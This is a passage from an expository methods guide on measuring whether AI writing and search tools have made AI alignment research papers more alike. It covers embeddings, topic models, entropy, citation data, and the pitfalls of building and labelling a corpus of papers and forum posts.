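# Detecting AI-induced convergence in a research field's publication record

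## What it means for a field to converge, and how AI could cause it

A research field converges when its papers become more similar to one another over time. Fields have always converged for ordinary reasons, such as researchers copying a method that works, a funder announcing a programme, or a popular textbook standardising the vocabulary. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, large language models have been another possible cause. These are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer questions. Researchers now use them to draft papers, find literature and think up projects, and a few companies supply most of them. Researchers who rely on the same few models might produce increasingly similar work without intending to or noticing.

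AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, is a useful field for testing AI-induced convergence because its researchers have easy access to AI tools. It is also an awkward one because its funding, workforce and subject matter all changed in the same years as the tools did.

To conclude that AI tools have narrowed a field, a researcher would need to show that its papers have become more alike, by more than the usual year-to-year variation, and that the similarity extends beyond phrasing to the papers' topics or approaches. The similarity should also be stronger among people who used the tools more, and nothing else that arrived at the same time should explain it equally well. Showing only that the papers have become more alike is evidence of convergence, but not that AI caused it.

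### Wording, topic and idea

Papers can converge in wording. In alignment, abstracts on unrelated problems might start to share stock sentences, such as an opening about increasingly capable systems and a close about safe deployment. Papers can also converge in topic, as when a growing share of the field's papers study sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Finally, they can converge in idea or method. For example, papers on deception, flattery and a model's awareness of being tested might all train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and report its accuracy.

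Any of these can happen without the others. If authors use the same chatbot to polish finished drafts, their wording converges but their topics and ideas don't change. If twenty groups take up scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot check themselves), the field has narrowed in topic. But one group may have models debate each other, another may train a critic and another may try to prove a theorem, so the range of ideas could even have grown. In the classifier example, a count of topics would show a healthy spread but wouldn't reveal that everyone was doing the same thing. Convergence of ideas is the hardest kind to measure and probably the most worrying, because a flaw in the common approach then affects all the work at once.

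One way to measure convergence is to compare embeddings of papers' texts. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Two lists **a** and **b** can be treated as arrows and are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, illustrate this with product ideas for students. An adjustable book holder is close to a laptop riser, since both are stands that make reading more comfortable, and a strap for attaching water bottles to backpacks is far from both. Embeddings also respond to style, so papers that sound alike may look closer in content than they are.

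A topic model is an algorithm that sorts texts into topics, or gives each text a mixture of topics, based on the words they contain. It finds words that tend to occur together, such as "reward", "preference" and "feedback", and a person then decides what each group is about. The output shows what share of the field's work was on each topic in a given year, so 2022 can be compared with 2025. Citation data record which earlier works each paper cites and which later works cite it. They depend much less on prose, so they are a useful check on the other two.

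### From the tools to the papers

AI could cause convergence most directly through drafting. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the same drafts and comments to three commercial models. In embedding space, the students' revisions moved the essays a little, in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them a long way in roughly the same direction, regardless of which company made the model. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One such edit reversed a student's judgement that the drawbacks of the cars outweighed the perks.

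So a tool used to edit wording can change content too. The same researchers also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of a model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. Access to the model was assigned at random, but people chose how much to use it, so heavy use may not have caused the increase. Researchers also have more reason than students or online volunteers to notice when an edit changes their claim.

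AI could also cause convergence less visibly, through literature search. If many alignment researchers ask the same assistant what is known about reward hacking (a system scoring well on its objective without doing the intended task), they may all get the same dozen papers in the same framing. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* argues that AI-mediated search and summary concentrate attention on prestigious sources and downplay uncertainty. The paper does not measure this effect, and ordinary search engines and citation counts already favour famous papers. If assistants add a lot to that existing bias, reference lists should become more alike even where the prose does not.

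AI could also cause convergence through peer review. An outside analysis estimated that language models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance, and gave scores one point higher on average. Because reviewers decide what enters the record, their use of language models could narrow it even if no author used one.

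### The brainstorming experiments

The best experimental evidence concerns brainstorming. Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung randomly assigned people to do small creative tasks with ChatGPT, with web search or with no help. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues reran the analysis in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*. They describe six experiments in which people using ChatGPT produced ideas that scored 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations higher on creativity.

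Each participant submitted only one idea, so any repetition would show up only across people. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reexamined the data for such repetition. According to their own institute's summary, Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, diversity was significantly lower with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments. The comparisons reuse the same five experiments, so they are weaker evidence than 45 separate tests. When the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In the group without AI, every idea was unique. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* also mentions an experiment with no clear drop in diversity, perhaps because the task left little room for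 variety in the first place.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a much smaller effect in a different task. They had 293 people write eight-sentence adventure stories, either unaided, with the option of one three-sentence plot idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. A separate panel of 600 readers rated the stories without knowing who had had help. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to up to five raised them by 8.1%. But the stories were also closer to the average of the others in their group, by 0.871 and 0.718 points on a 100-point similarity scale, or 10.7% and 8.9% of the range among unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the model but the stories as a whole become less varied.

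Common phrasing apparently doesn't fully explain the similarity among AI-generated product ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4. The average similarity between ideas was 0.221 for the students, 0.414 for the model, and 0.428 for the model when its prompt included examples. They then had a language model reword all 400 ideas, which should remove most differences of style, and 80 to 90% of the gap remained. No person selected or edited the model's ideas, so the figures describe its raw output, not what a researcher would keep. Losing some of the variety may also matter little, because customers were less willing to buy a student's idea the further it was from anything the model had produced.

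### Why a field may behave differently

The experiments gave everyone the same task, and often nearly the same prompt. Knowledge at Wharton reports that similar prompts probably caused part of the overlap, and Doshi and Hauser fixed the prompt themselves. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends their experiment by varying the plot ideas that writers receive, and attributes the lost diversity to the similarity of those ideas rather than to an inherent limit of the technology. Alignment researchers, by contrast, bring different problems, results and half-finished notes to a chatbot. The tools have changed too. Terwiesch and colleagues found that more recent models give more varied ideas, and that pooling models from several companies increases the variety further, though no single model reached the human level.

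A deeper difficulty is estimating the baseline, the value an indicator would have had without the tools. A laboratory experiment has a control group for this, but a field doesn't, so analysts have to use earlier years or researchers less exposed to the tools. They also can't take a baseline from another setting, because it varies by task. In the datasets that Terwiesch and colleagues assembled, the average similarity of purely human ideas ranged from 0.112 to 0.382 depending on the task, so a similarity of 0.3 could be high for one task and low for another.

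Laboratory studies may also use the wrong baseline for a field. Most of them compare people using AI with people working alone, whereas researchers read each other's papers and go to the same workshops. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) comes closer to this situation, because its participants saw ideas from earlier participants. In the control condition, people converged on each other's ideas over time. Mixing in many ideas from ChatGPT increased collective diversity, though it did not make individuals more creative. Its tentative explanation is that merely seeing a model's ideas may widen people's thinking, while working closely with the model narrows it.

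Researchers also have reason to avoid obvious ideas, since somebody else may publish them first, whereas Doshi and Hauser offered no reward for originality. But the effect may not be smaller outside the laboratory. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who received a list of strategies from a model produced more similar ideas than people who received nothing, while those who received a list of ideas did not. The differences between groups persisted after the help ended. If the same happens in research, asking a chatbot how to approach a problem could narrow a field more than asking it for answers, and a researcher's current use of AI would understate its influence. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports signs of narrowing in real research texts too, in this case US grant proposals.

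### Monoculture or wider reach

Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe the broadest version of this worry in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They compare a science that depends on AI to a farm that grows one crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to a single pest. In a "monoculture of knowing", researchers favour the questions and methods that AI tools handle well. Something similar happened in social science when online studies became popular and questionnaires spread at the expense of observing behaviour. In a "monoculture of knowers", the standpoint built into the tools displaces the varied standpoints of people. Scientists may not notice either change, because they mistake the hypotheses their tools can test for all the hypotheses there are. Messeri and Crockett argue that these are risks, but do not measure whether any field has narrowed.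 If they are right, asking researchers whether their field has narrowed is not a reliable test, and detecting it requires examining the papers.

AI could also widen the range of knowledge a researcher can draw on. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model it as a better way to search combinations of existing knowledge, with human judgement still necessary, and expect the gains to vary considerably across fields and stages of research. An alignment researcher with a machine-learning background can now get a usable introduction to contract theory or control engineering in an afternoon. This should lead to more unusual combinations of sources in reference lists.

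AI could make the sources within each paper more varied while making the papers more similar to one another. Suppose five hundred researchers each ask a model which other discipline bears on their problem, and most get the same area of economics as the answer. Their papers would then draw on a wider range of sources than before, but most would have widened in the same direction. A study of these papers would report widening if it measured only the variety within them, and narrowing if it measured only the distance between them.

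### AI as a tool and AI as a subject

"AI is narrowing science" can also mean that many researchers have started to study AI. This is a large part of the complaint in *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, by Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, which describes social and behavioural scientists rebranding themselves as AI researchers and looking for an "AI angle" in every project. Researchers can study AI without using it in their work, and those who draft every paper with a chatbot may be studying something unrelated, such as medieval trade.

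AI as a subject of study and AI as a research tool are especially easy to confuse in alignment, because the field has always studied AI and now usually experiments on language models. A paper that mentions GPT-4 forty times probably tested GPT-4, and the mentions are not evidence that AI helped write the paper. The term "AI" also covers many kinds of tool. The study behind University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* links AI use to a 4.63% contraction in the topics scientists study. It counts a variety of machine-learning techniques as AI, as Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out, so its finding is not about chatbots.

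### The order of work

A study of an actual field has to take its steps in a particular order, since each depends on the one before.

1. Choose the corpus, the fixed set of papers and posts that stands for the field. If a forum doubles in size halfway through the period, the mix of texts changes, and that can look just like a change in what researchers think.
2. Compute the indicators, the numbers that should track convergence, with at least one each for wording, topic and idea.
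3. Test whether the indicators moved by more than their normal variation, and away from the trend they were already on before 2023.
4. Test rival causes, such as a new funder or a wave of new researchers, that could have produced the same pattern.
5. Estimate the part due to AI use, by comparing researchers or groups with more and less exposure to the tools.

If the third step finds no narrowing, nobody can claim that the field narrowed, but AI could still have kept it from spreading out. Alignment gained many new people after 2023, and they might have been expected to bring new topics, so a flat line could combine a widening from newcomers with a narrowing from AI. The last two steps are therefore still useful for anyone interested in the effect of the tools, and not only in the state of the field.

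## Choosing the papers and forum posts to measure

Nobody keeps a register of alignment papers, so a study of the field has to start by deciding which papers belong to it. Alignment overlaps with older work on reliable machine learning, and its researchers publish at conferences, on preprint servers, on company websites and on forums. The field can appear to narrow or widen over the same years, depending on which work a study includes.

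### Defining the field

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) studied how AI safety research treats racial harm, so they first had to separate safety papers from all others. They collected the titles and abstracts of main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: four in machine learning, three in natural language processing and three in AI ethics. Dropping 54 papers without a usable abstract left 69,290. They counted a paper as safety research if its main focus was understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They put work on robustness and explanation for narrower systems, such as image classifiers, into a separate reliability class. They chose this narrow definition of safety because AI developers use it in their own safety frameworks.

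A language model sorted the papers in two stages. First, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public, read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. It was instructed to label unclear cases as ethics or safety, and it classified 3,172 papers as safety. A later version of the model then reread these papers with a much longer prompt that included worked borderline cases, and rated whether safety was a side note, an equal goal or the main goal of each. Removing the papers that treated safety as a side note left 2,182.

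To check the labels, Silva and Oduro reran both stages on samples with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. They report Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two labellers would reach by assigning labels at random in their usual proportions. On whether to keep a paper at the first stage, the models agreed 98% of the time, with a κ of 0.89. On whether safety was more than a side note, they agreed 85% of the time, with a κ of 0.46. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, which is high because most papers pass this test. One of the two researchers labelled every disagreement by hand and agreed with the study's label in 12 of 30 cases at the first stage and 29 of 34 at the second. All 18 first-stage errors were papers that the study should have dropped, and the second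 stage is meant to remove such papers. Nobody checked papers on which both models agreed, so errors common to both would have gone unnoticed.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, included only papers whose main contribution was to safety or ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve venues and kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41.3%. They therefore used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the matches by main contribution, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

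Each classification passes its own tests, but they disagree widely about which papers count as safety. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of the papers by title. Of the 2,091 that Roytburg and Miller call ethics, 81.1% also fall in the newer study's ethics class. Of the 1,882 that they call safety, only 27.3% fall in its safety class, while 31.0% fall under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics. The disagreement comes mostly from how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller include robustness, uncertainty and formal verification, and their keywords also match papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as those on reinforcement learning methods that act conservatively. High agreement between two models given the same prompt shows that the prompt is clear, but it doesn't show whether the prompt describes the right field.

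### How a definition can create or hide a trend

Suppose a broad corpus contains alignment papers and older reliability papers, and let p be the share that are alignment papers. Let *a* be the average distance between two alignment papers, *b* the average between two reliability papers and *c* the average between one of each. The average distance between two papers drawn at random is then

p²*a* + (1 − p)²*b* + 2p(1 − p)*c*

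With invented values of 0.4 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*, the broad corpus can give the wrong answer in either direction.

| What happens among alignment papers | Alignment papers only | Broad corpus |
|---|---|---|
| They stay as varied as before, and their share rises from 50% to 90% | 0.40 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.47 |
| They become more alike, and their share rises from 10% to 50% | 0.40 to 0.30 | 0.47 to 0.58 |

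In the first case, the broad corpus shows a narrowing that did not happen within either group, and in the second it hides a real narrowing.

The second case is probably closer to what happened in alignment. Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition and count 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and different venues, and reports about 600 safety papers (9%) in 2022 and over 2,000 (12%) in 2025. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest a small, fast-growing core inside a larger, slower-growing body of safety work.

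The narrow definition therefore suits a study of alignment better, but it leaves a small baseline. By subtraction, only 160 of the 2,182 confirmed papers date from 2020 to 2022, the years that have to serve as the baseline. A study that needs more information about the field before ChatGPT has to get nearly all of it from other sources.

### The 2022 dataset and a fall that never happened

The best of those other sources is the dataset from *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which was collected just before chatbots became common. It contains 707 alignment papers from arXiv, where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for technical discussion. It also includes, for comparison, 28,259 posts from LessWrong, the larger general forum from which the Alignment Forum grew. Much of the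 rest is blogs, books, reports, interview transcripts and wiki entries. Kirchner and colleagues based their analysis on the arXiv papers and the Alignment Forum posts.

They didn't define which arXiv papers to include. They started with a 2020 bibliography of alignment papers and extended it with two other bibliographies, a newsletter and papers they found themselves. In their yearly counts, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept growing. They suspected that the way they had collected the papers caused the drop, since the original bibliography stopped in 2020 and their additions might not have kept up.

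To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of arXiv papers to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 others that those papers cited. On papers held back from training, its AUC was 0.75, meaning it ranked a random alignment paper above a random cited paper about three times in four. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%, a threshold they chose partly by reading examples. This added 4,621 papers and turned the fall into a rise about as steep as the forum's, which showed that the fall had come from the bibliography and not from the field.

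The repair worked for counting papers but would be risky for measuring convergence. The classifier selects papers that resemble the alignment papers already on the list. A new line of work that resembles none of them gets a low score and is left out, so the corpus loses some of the variety the study is meant to measure. The problem is worst if the study uses the same embeddings to select papers and to measure dispersion. Also, with an AUC of 0.75, many of the 4,621 additions are probably not alignment papers.

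### What exists now

StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* is the direct successor to the 2022 collection. According to its card, volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind the website AI Safety Info, maintain the program that collects the texts. But a copy of the dataset's file list from August 2024 shows that the latest upload was then nine months old. In 2026, a developer who works on the code wrote that the published files were out of date and the code needed work. The public files are therefore a reasonable source for the years before ChatGPT and roughly the first year after it, but not for the later period, when AI use became routine.

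The same developer was commenting on a LessWrong post, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which describes a newer attempt, a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its compiler started with about 350 papers that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had found, partly from existing lists. He then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and had Claude read and summarise the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. He warns that the database is biased towards its starting papers and recent years, and that it underrepresents blog posts.

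For a convergence study, the citation rule is a bigger problem than the gaps. Every paper that entered this way cites at least three works from the same list of 350, so the rule itself makes the reference lists overlap. The rule is also harder to meet in early years, because a paper from 2020 can cite only what existed by then. Citation indicators computed on this database would therefore partly reflect how the compiler built it. The database is still useful for finding papers that another search has missed.

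No maintained collection covers the whole period and all the main sources, so a new study will probably have to assemble its own. For preprints, Cornell University publishes arXiv's titles, abstracts, dates and categories as a single dataset. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) uses this dataset to study machine-written papers. It takes up to 500 papers a month from each field between 2020 and 2025, and uses those from 2020–2022 to correct its estimates. Taking the same number each month is worth copying because it keeps the sample size from changing as a field grows.

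### What peer-reviewed venues leave out

Conference proceedings are the tidiest source because their papers have dates, abstracts and a fairly stable standard of admission. Roytburg and Miller add that preprints have not passed review, and that counting them alongside conference papers risks counting the same work twice. These are good reasons to use only conference papers in a study of who writes with whom, such as theirs, but a study of how varied alignment research is would miss whole areas of the field.

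Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72% of the safety research in the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified. Control (keeping a possibly uncooperative model from doing damage), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for 28 papers in six years, two of them on control. Anyone who follows the field will have read more than two papers on control, so most of that work must appear elsewhere or carry another label. A conference corpus is therefore almost useless for measuring whether ideas in these areas have converged.

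Theory is missing from conference papers for an older reason. Kirchner and colleagues found that work on the foundations of alignment, on human values and on governance tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied work tended to appear on arXiv. If researchers move from theory to experiments, a study of conferences alone will detect the increase in experiments but not the decline in theory.

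A literature review that prefers journals and indexed proceedings can give a rather different picture of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They kept 383 papers from 2,666 search results and another 117 papers found by following citations. The largest group of the papers they kept is about noisy data and outliers. They acknowledge that their method leaves out much company research, most preprints and the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, so it cannot show much about the effect of chatbots.

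Company publications are easy to miss, even for a compiler who wants to include them. A commenter on the Claude-built database suggested adding Transformer Circuits, a website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. The compiler found that the database already had the arXiv versions of most of the site's papers but lacked two papers. The commenter added that the site also has valuable monthly updates and many extra results on its web pages. A corpus built only from arXiv would probably miss these updates and extra results.

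### Dates, duplicates and exclusions

A paper's year can mean when the authors wrote it, posted it or presented it. Conference review takes months, so many papers in 2023 proceedings describe work from 2022, before most researchers had used a chatbot. The date of the first arXiv version is usually closer to when the paper was written. But authors can revise a preprint, and an abstract downloaded today may be a 2025 rewrite of a 2021 text. A study of wording needs the first version, because otherwise AI edits may be dated to years before the tools existed.

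The set of venues also changes from year to year. The North American meeting on computational linguistics, one of the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's corpus, did not take place in 2020 or 2023. Roytburg and Miller could not include the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, because the official collections did not have them yet. Those two conferences supply 43% of the 2025 papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus. A chart that runs to 2025 without them could appear to show a change in the field's topics when only the set of conferences has changed.

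Duplicates affect some indicators far more than others. In a set of 1,000 texts where 100 papers appear twice, once on arXiv and once in proceedings, only 100 of the 499,500 possible pairs are duplicates, so they hardly change the average distance between texts. But 200 of the texts have a near-identical neighbour, which lowers the average distance from each text to its closest neighbour by about a fifth. If authors post their work in more places each year, this closest-neighbour distance will fall even if the research is as varied as ever. Matching on titles catches many duplicates but misses those whose titles changed between versions, so a second pass should compare authors and abstracts.

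Exclusions are easy to overlook because they tend to be listed in an appendix. Silva and Oduro leave out workshops, demonstrations, tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and Findings (a secondary series for papers accepted at language-processing conferences). Roytburg and Miller include Findings and workshops whose papers appear in the proceedings. New topics tend to appear first in workshops, and benchmark tracks probably hold a lot of work on evaluating models. Leaving them out is defensible, provided the study does so for every year and doesn't then describe the missing topics as rare.

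### Forum posts as data

The corpus should include forum posts because much alignment theory appears only there, but they need separate treatment. Many have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs instead. This was sensible, but it meant comparing the opening of an informal post with the summary of a finished paper. Forum posts and arXiv papers tended to fall in different regions of their embedding map. Some of that distance is probably due to format, so a change in the ratio of posts to papers will change the spread of the combined corpus even if neither group changes.

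Posts also tend to link to other work in the text instead of listing references. Citation databases mostly don't record these links, so calculating citation indicators would require a separate program to extract them, and the results wouldn't be comparable with those for papers. A few people can also dominate a forum. Kirchner and colleagues found that most researchers in their combined sample had published fewer than five items, while some had published more than 60, so an indicator could change because one prolific author joined or left.

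Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, and Kirchner and colleagues note that authors often repost or announce blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum. A post that announces a paper repeats the paper's idea in different words, so it should usually be left out of a combined corpus. A study of wording could keep such pairs to compare how the same people write in papers and posts.

LessWrong's admission rules are the most serious defect for a study of AI use, because they filter posts based on AI use. The earlier rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text and asked established members not to post unedited or lightly edited AI output. The 2026 rules, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, require members to put AI-written text in marked blocks. The site also automatically rejects posts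 that score above a threshold on an AI-text detector, now including posts by established members. Published posts will therefore look less machine-written than submitted ones, and a jump in any wording indicator around a rule change may result from moderation.

The marked blocks do not solve the problem either. In the discussion of the new rules, one established member said that he had written several of his widely read posts with substantial help from a language model, and a moderator answered that the detector would not have flagged any of them. Other members dictate a draft and have a model clean it up, which the moderators accept if the editing is light. An unmarked post may therefore still involve substantial help from a model. A program that saves only plain text also loses the labels, which are in the page's code, so a model's paragraphs look like the author's own.

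The rules count text as human if a person wrote it, even if a language model helped to find the facts or develop the arguments, so they restrict AI wording much more than AI ideas. If forum posts since 2026 keep their variety of wording but lose variety of ideas, the rules might be the reason.

### What to fix before computing anything

The definition should be written down before anyone computes an indicator, and the same text should apply to every year. If the definition changes with the field, researchers can't tell a change in the research from a change in what counts as research. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) illustrates the human work involved. It started from 37,260 abstracts in an archive of language-processing papers and found 1,089 with at least two alignment keywords. Annotators read 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment.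 They needed a written definition even after the keyword search, because more than a third of the papers they checked used alignment terms without focusing on alignment.

Even a frozen definition is biased towards the period it comes from. Silva and Oduro took theirs largely from research agendas and company frameworks published in 2025. A definition from that year may overlook lines of work from 2020 that researchers later abandoned, making the early field look less varied than it was, which could hide a real narrowing. A definition written in 2020 would miss topics invented since, and could make the later field look too narrow. It is sensible to freeze one definition from each period, apply both to all years, and place more trust in a change that appears under both.

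The labels need checking year by year. Silva and Oduro drew their validation samples from all six years together, so their agreement figures do not show whether errors were more common in some years. Suppose that 30% of the papers labelled alignment in 2020 actually belong to other fields, but only 10% in 2025. If two alignment papers are 0.4 apart on average and any pair that includes a mislabelled paper is 0.8 apart, the average distance falls from 0.60 to 0.48 because the labels improved. Hand-labelling 100 papers from each year would reveal a difference in error rates of that size. The study should also save every label it uses. Silva and Oduro ran their models at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, so a rerun could produce a slightly different corpus.

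Abstracts also change in how they present the work. If AI editing adds a line about safe deployment to papers on ordinary machine learning, a classifier that reads only abstracts may start to include them. AI editing would then affect which papers are in the corpus as well as how they are written. Someone should read the introduction and methods of a sample of borderline papers from each year to see whether the research matches the abstract.

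Researchers also have to choose which venues and forums to include, which date and version of each text to use, how to remove duplicates, and when the data end. Conference papers, preprints and forum posts should each have their own series, with a combined figure only if their proportions stay fixed. Because the early years have so few papers, it is better to treat 2020–2022 as one baseline period and draw equally large samples from later years than to plot 34 papers from 2020 against 1,282 from 2025. Publishing a dated record of these choices before the first result also protects researchers from the temptation to adjust the corpus until the trend looks right.

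## Topic shares and entropy

Once the corpus is fixed, the simplest measure is how its papers are distributed across topics, and whether they concentrate in fewer topics over time. A topic model gives each topic's share, and entropy summarizes the shares as one number per year. Entropy is easy to calculate, but choices made beforehand can determine whether the field appears to widen or narrow.

### From words to topic shares

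The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. It ignores the order of words and uses only how often each word occurs in each text. It assumes that a topic is a set of probabilities for words and that a paper is a mixture of topics. The probability of finding word *w* in paper *d* is then

p(*w* | *d*) = Σ p(*w* | topic *k*) × p(topic *k* | *d*), summed over all topics *k*

Only the words are known, so the program has to estimate both factors on the right. A common method has five steps.

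1. The analyst chooses the number of topics, and the program assigns every word in every paper to one of them at random.
2. The program then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each. It favours topics that are already common in that paper and in which that word is already common.
3. After many passes, words that tend to occur in the same papers, such as "jailbreak", "attack" and "prompt", mostly end up in the same topic.
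4. The share of a paper's words in each topic is the paper's mixture. An abstract on detecting deception from a model's internal activity might come out as 60% interpretability, 30% deception and 10% evaluation.
5. Averaging the mixtures of all the papers from one year gives the field's topic shares for that year.

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, measured yearly topic shares in about 12,500 computational linguistics papers. They ran LDA with 100 topics, kept the 36 they found relevant, and chose seed words by hand for 10 more that the first run had covered badly. They then reran the model from those 46 topics. The yearly shares showed probabilistic methods rising from 1988 and research on meaning declining sharply between 1978 and 2001. Speech recognition spiked between 1989 and 1994, but a speech workshop added its papers to the archive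 in exactly those years.

Many newer topic models use embeddings instead of word counts. They group texts whose embeddings lie close together and usually give each text a single topic, with a leftover class for texts that fit no topic. A topic's share in a given year is then the fraction of that year's papers assigned to it.

### From shares to an effective number

If the shares of the topics in a year are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_K, their entropy is

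H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of the topic shares, H, is 0 when all the work is on one topic and highest, at ln K, when all K topics are equally large. The effective number of topics, exp(H), is easier to picture. It is the number of equally large topics that would give the same entropy. Four topics with 25% each have an entropy of 1.39 and an effective number of 4. If one grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the entropy falls to 0.94 and the effective number to 2.6, although all four topics still exist.

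Some researchers use base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits and make the effective number of topics 2 to the power H. Researchers don't always state the base. Hall and colleagues plot entropies above 4.6, the maximum for their 100-topic model with natural logarithms, so their values must be in bits. An entropy of 5 bits means 32 effective topics. Treating that 5 as an entropy computed with natural logarithms would give 148, more than their model contained.

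"Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models" reports the entropy of three conferences separately. COLING had historically been the broadest. ACL started narrow, became nearly as broad during the 1990s and then narrowed over the last eight years of the data. The abstract describes all three conferences as becoming broader over time, but this is true of ACL only if the comparison starts early enough. A study of alignment that compares 2025 with a single earlier year has the same problem.

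Hall and colleagues also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to check whether the conferences were becoming more alike. For two sets of topic shares, this divergence is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. It ranges from 0, when the two sets are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when they have no topic in common. The divergences fell over time, and the difference between ACL and EMNLP, the third conference, almost disappeared. Alignment research could change in the same way, with each laboratory broadening its programme until all the programmes are much the same. A study should therefore calculate entropy for each large group or venue as well as for the field.

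### Choices that change the answer

No number of topics is correct for every purpose. A model with ten topics may put all of interpretability in one, while a model with two hundred may have separate topics for sparse autoencoders, probes and circuit analysis. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested LDA on artificial texts made from ten known topics. The model's instability between runs tended to show a minimum, a plateau or a visible change near ten topics, so it is a useful guide, but the minimum was not always at exactly ten. Coherence, a common score for how well a topic's words go together, could be high even with too few topics. It is safest to calculate the trend for several numbers of topics and to distrust a change that appears at only one of them.

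The analyst also has to choose between fitting one topic model to all years and fitting a separate model to each. Separate models are a poor choice for measuring convergence because a model set to produce 50 topics will produce 50 even in a narrow year, by drawing finer distinctions, and this can hide the narrowing. A single model keeps the topics constant, but the years with the most papers shape them. In a field that grows as fast as alignment, recent work will get many fine topics and early work a few coarse ones, so the early years will look narrower than they were.

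*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used one topic model for two periods of language-processing research, then checked whether the periods were comparable. In 39 of the 70 topics, covering 62% of papers, neither period supplied more than 60% of the papers after adjusting for period size. The paper also keeps the trained model so that future papers are labelled consistently, but this means papers on new subjects have to be assigned to existing topics.

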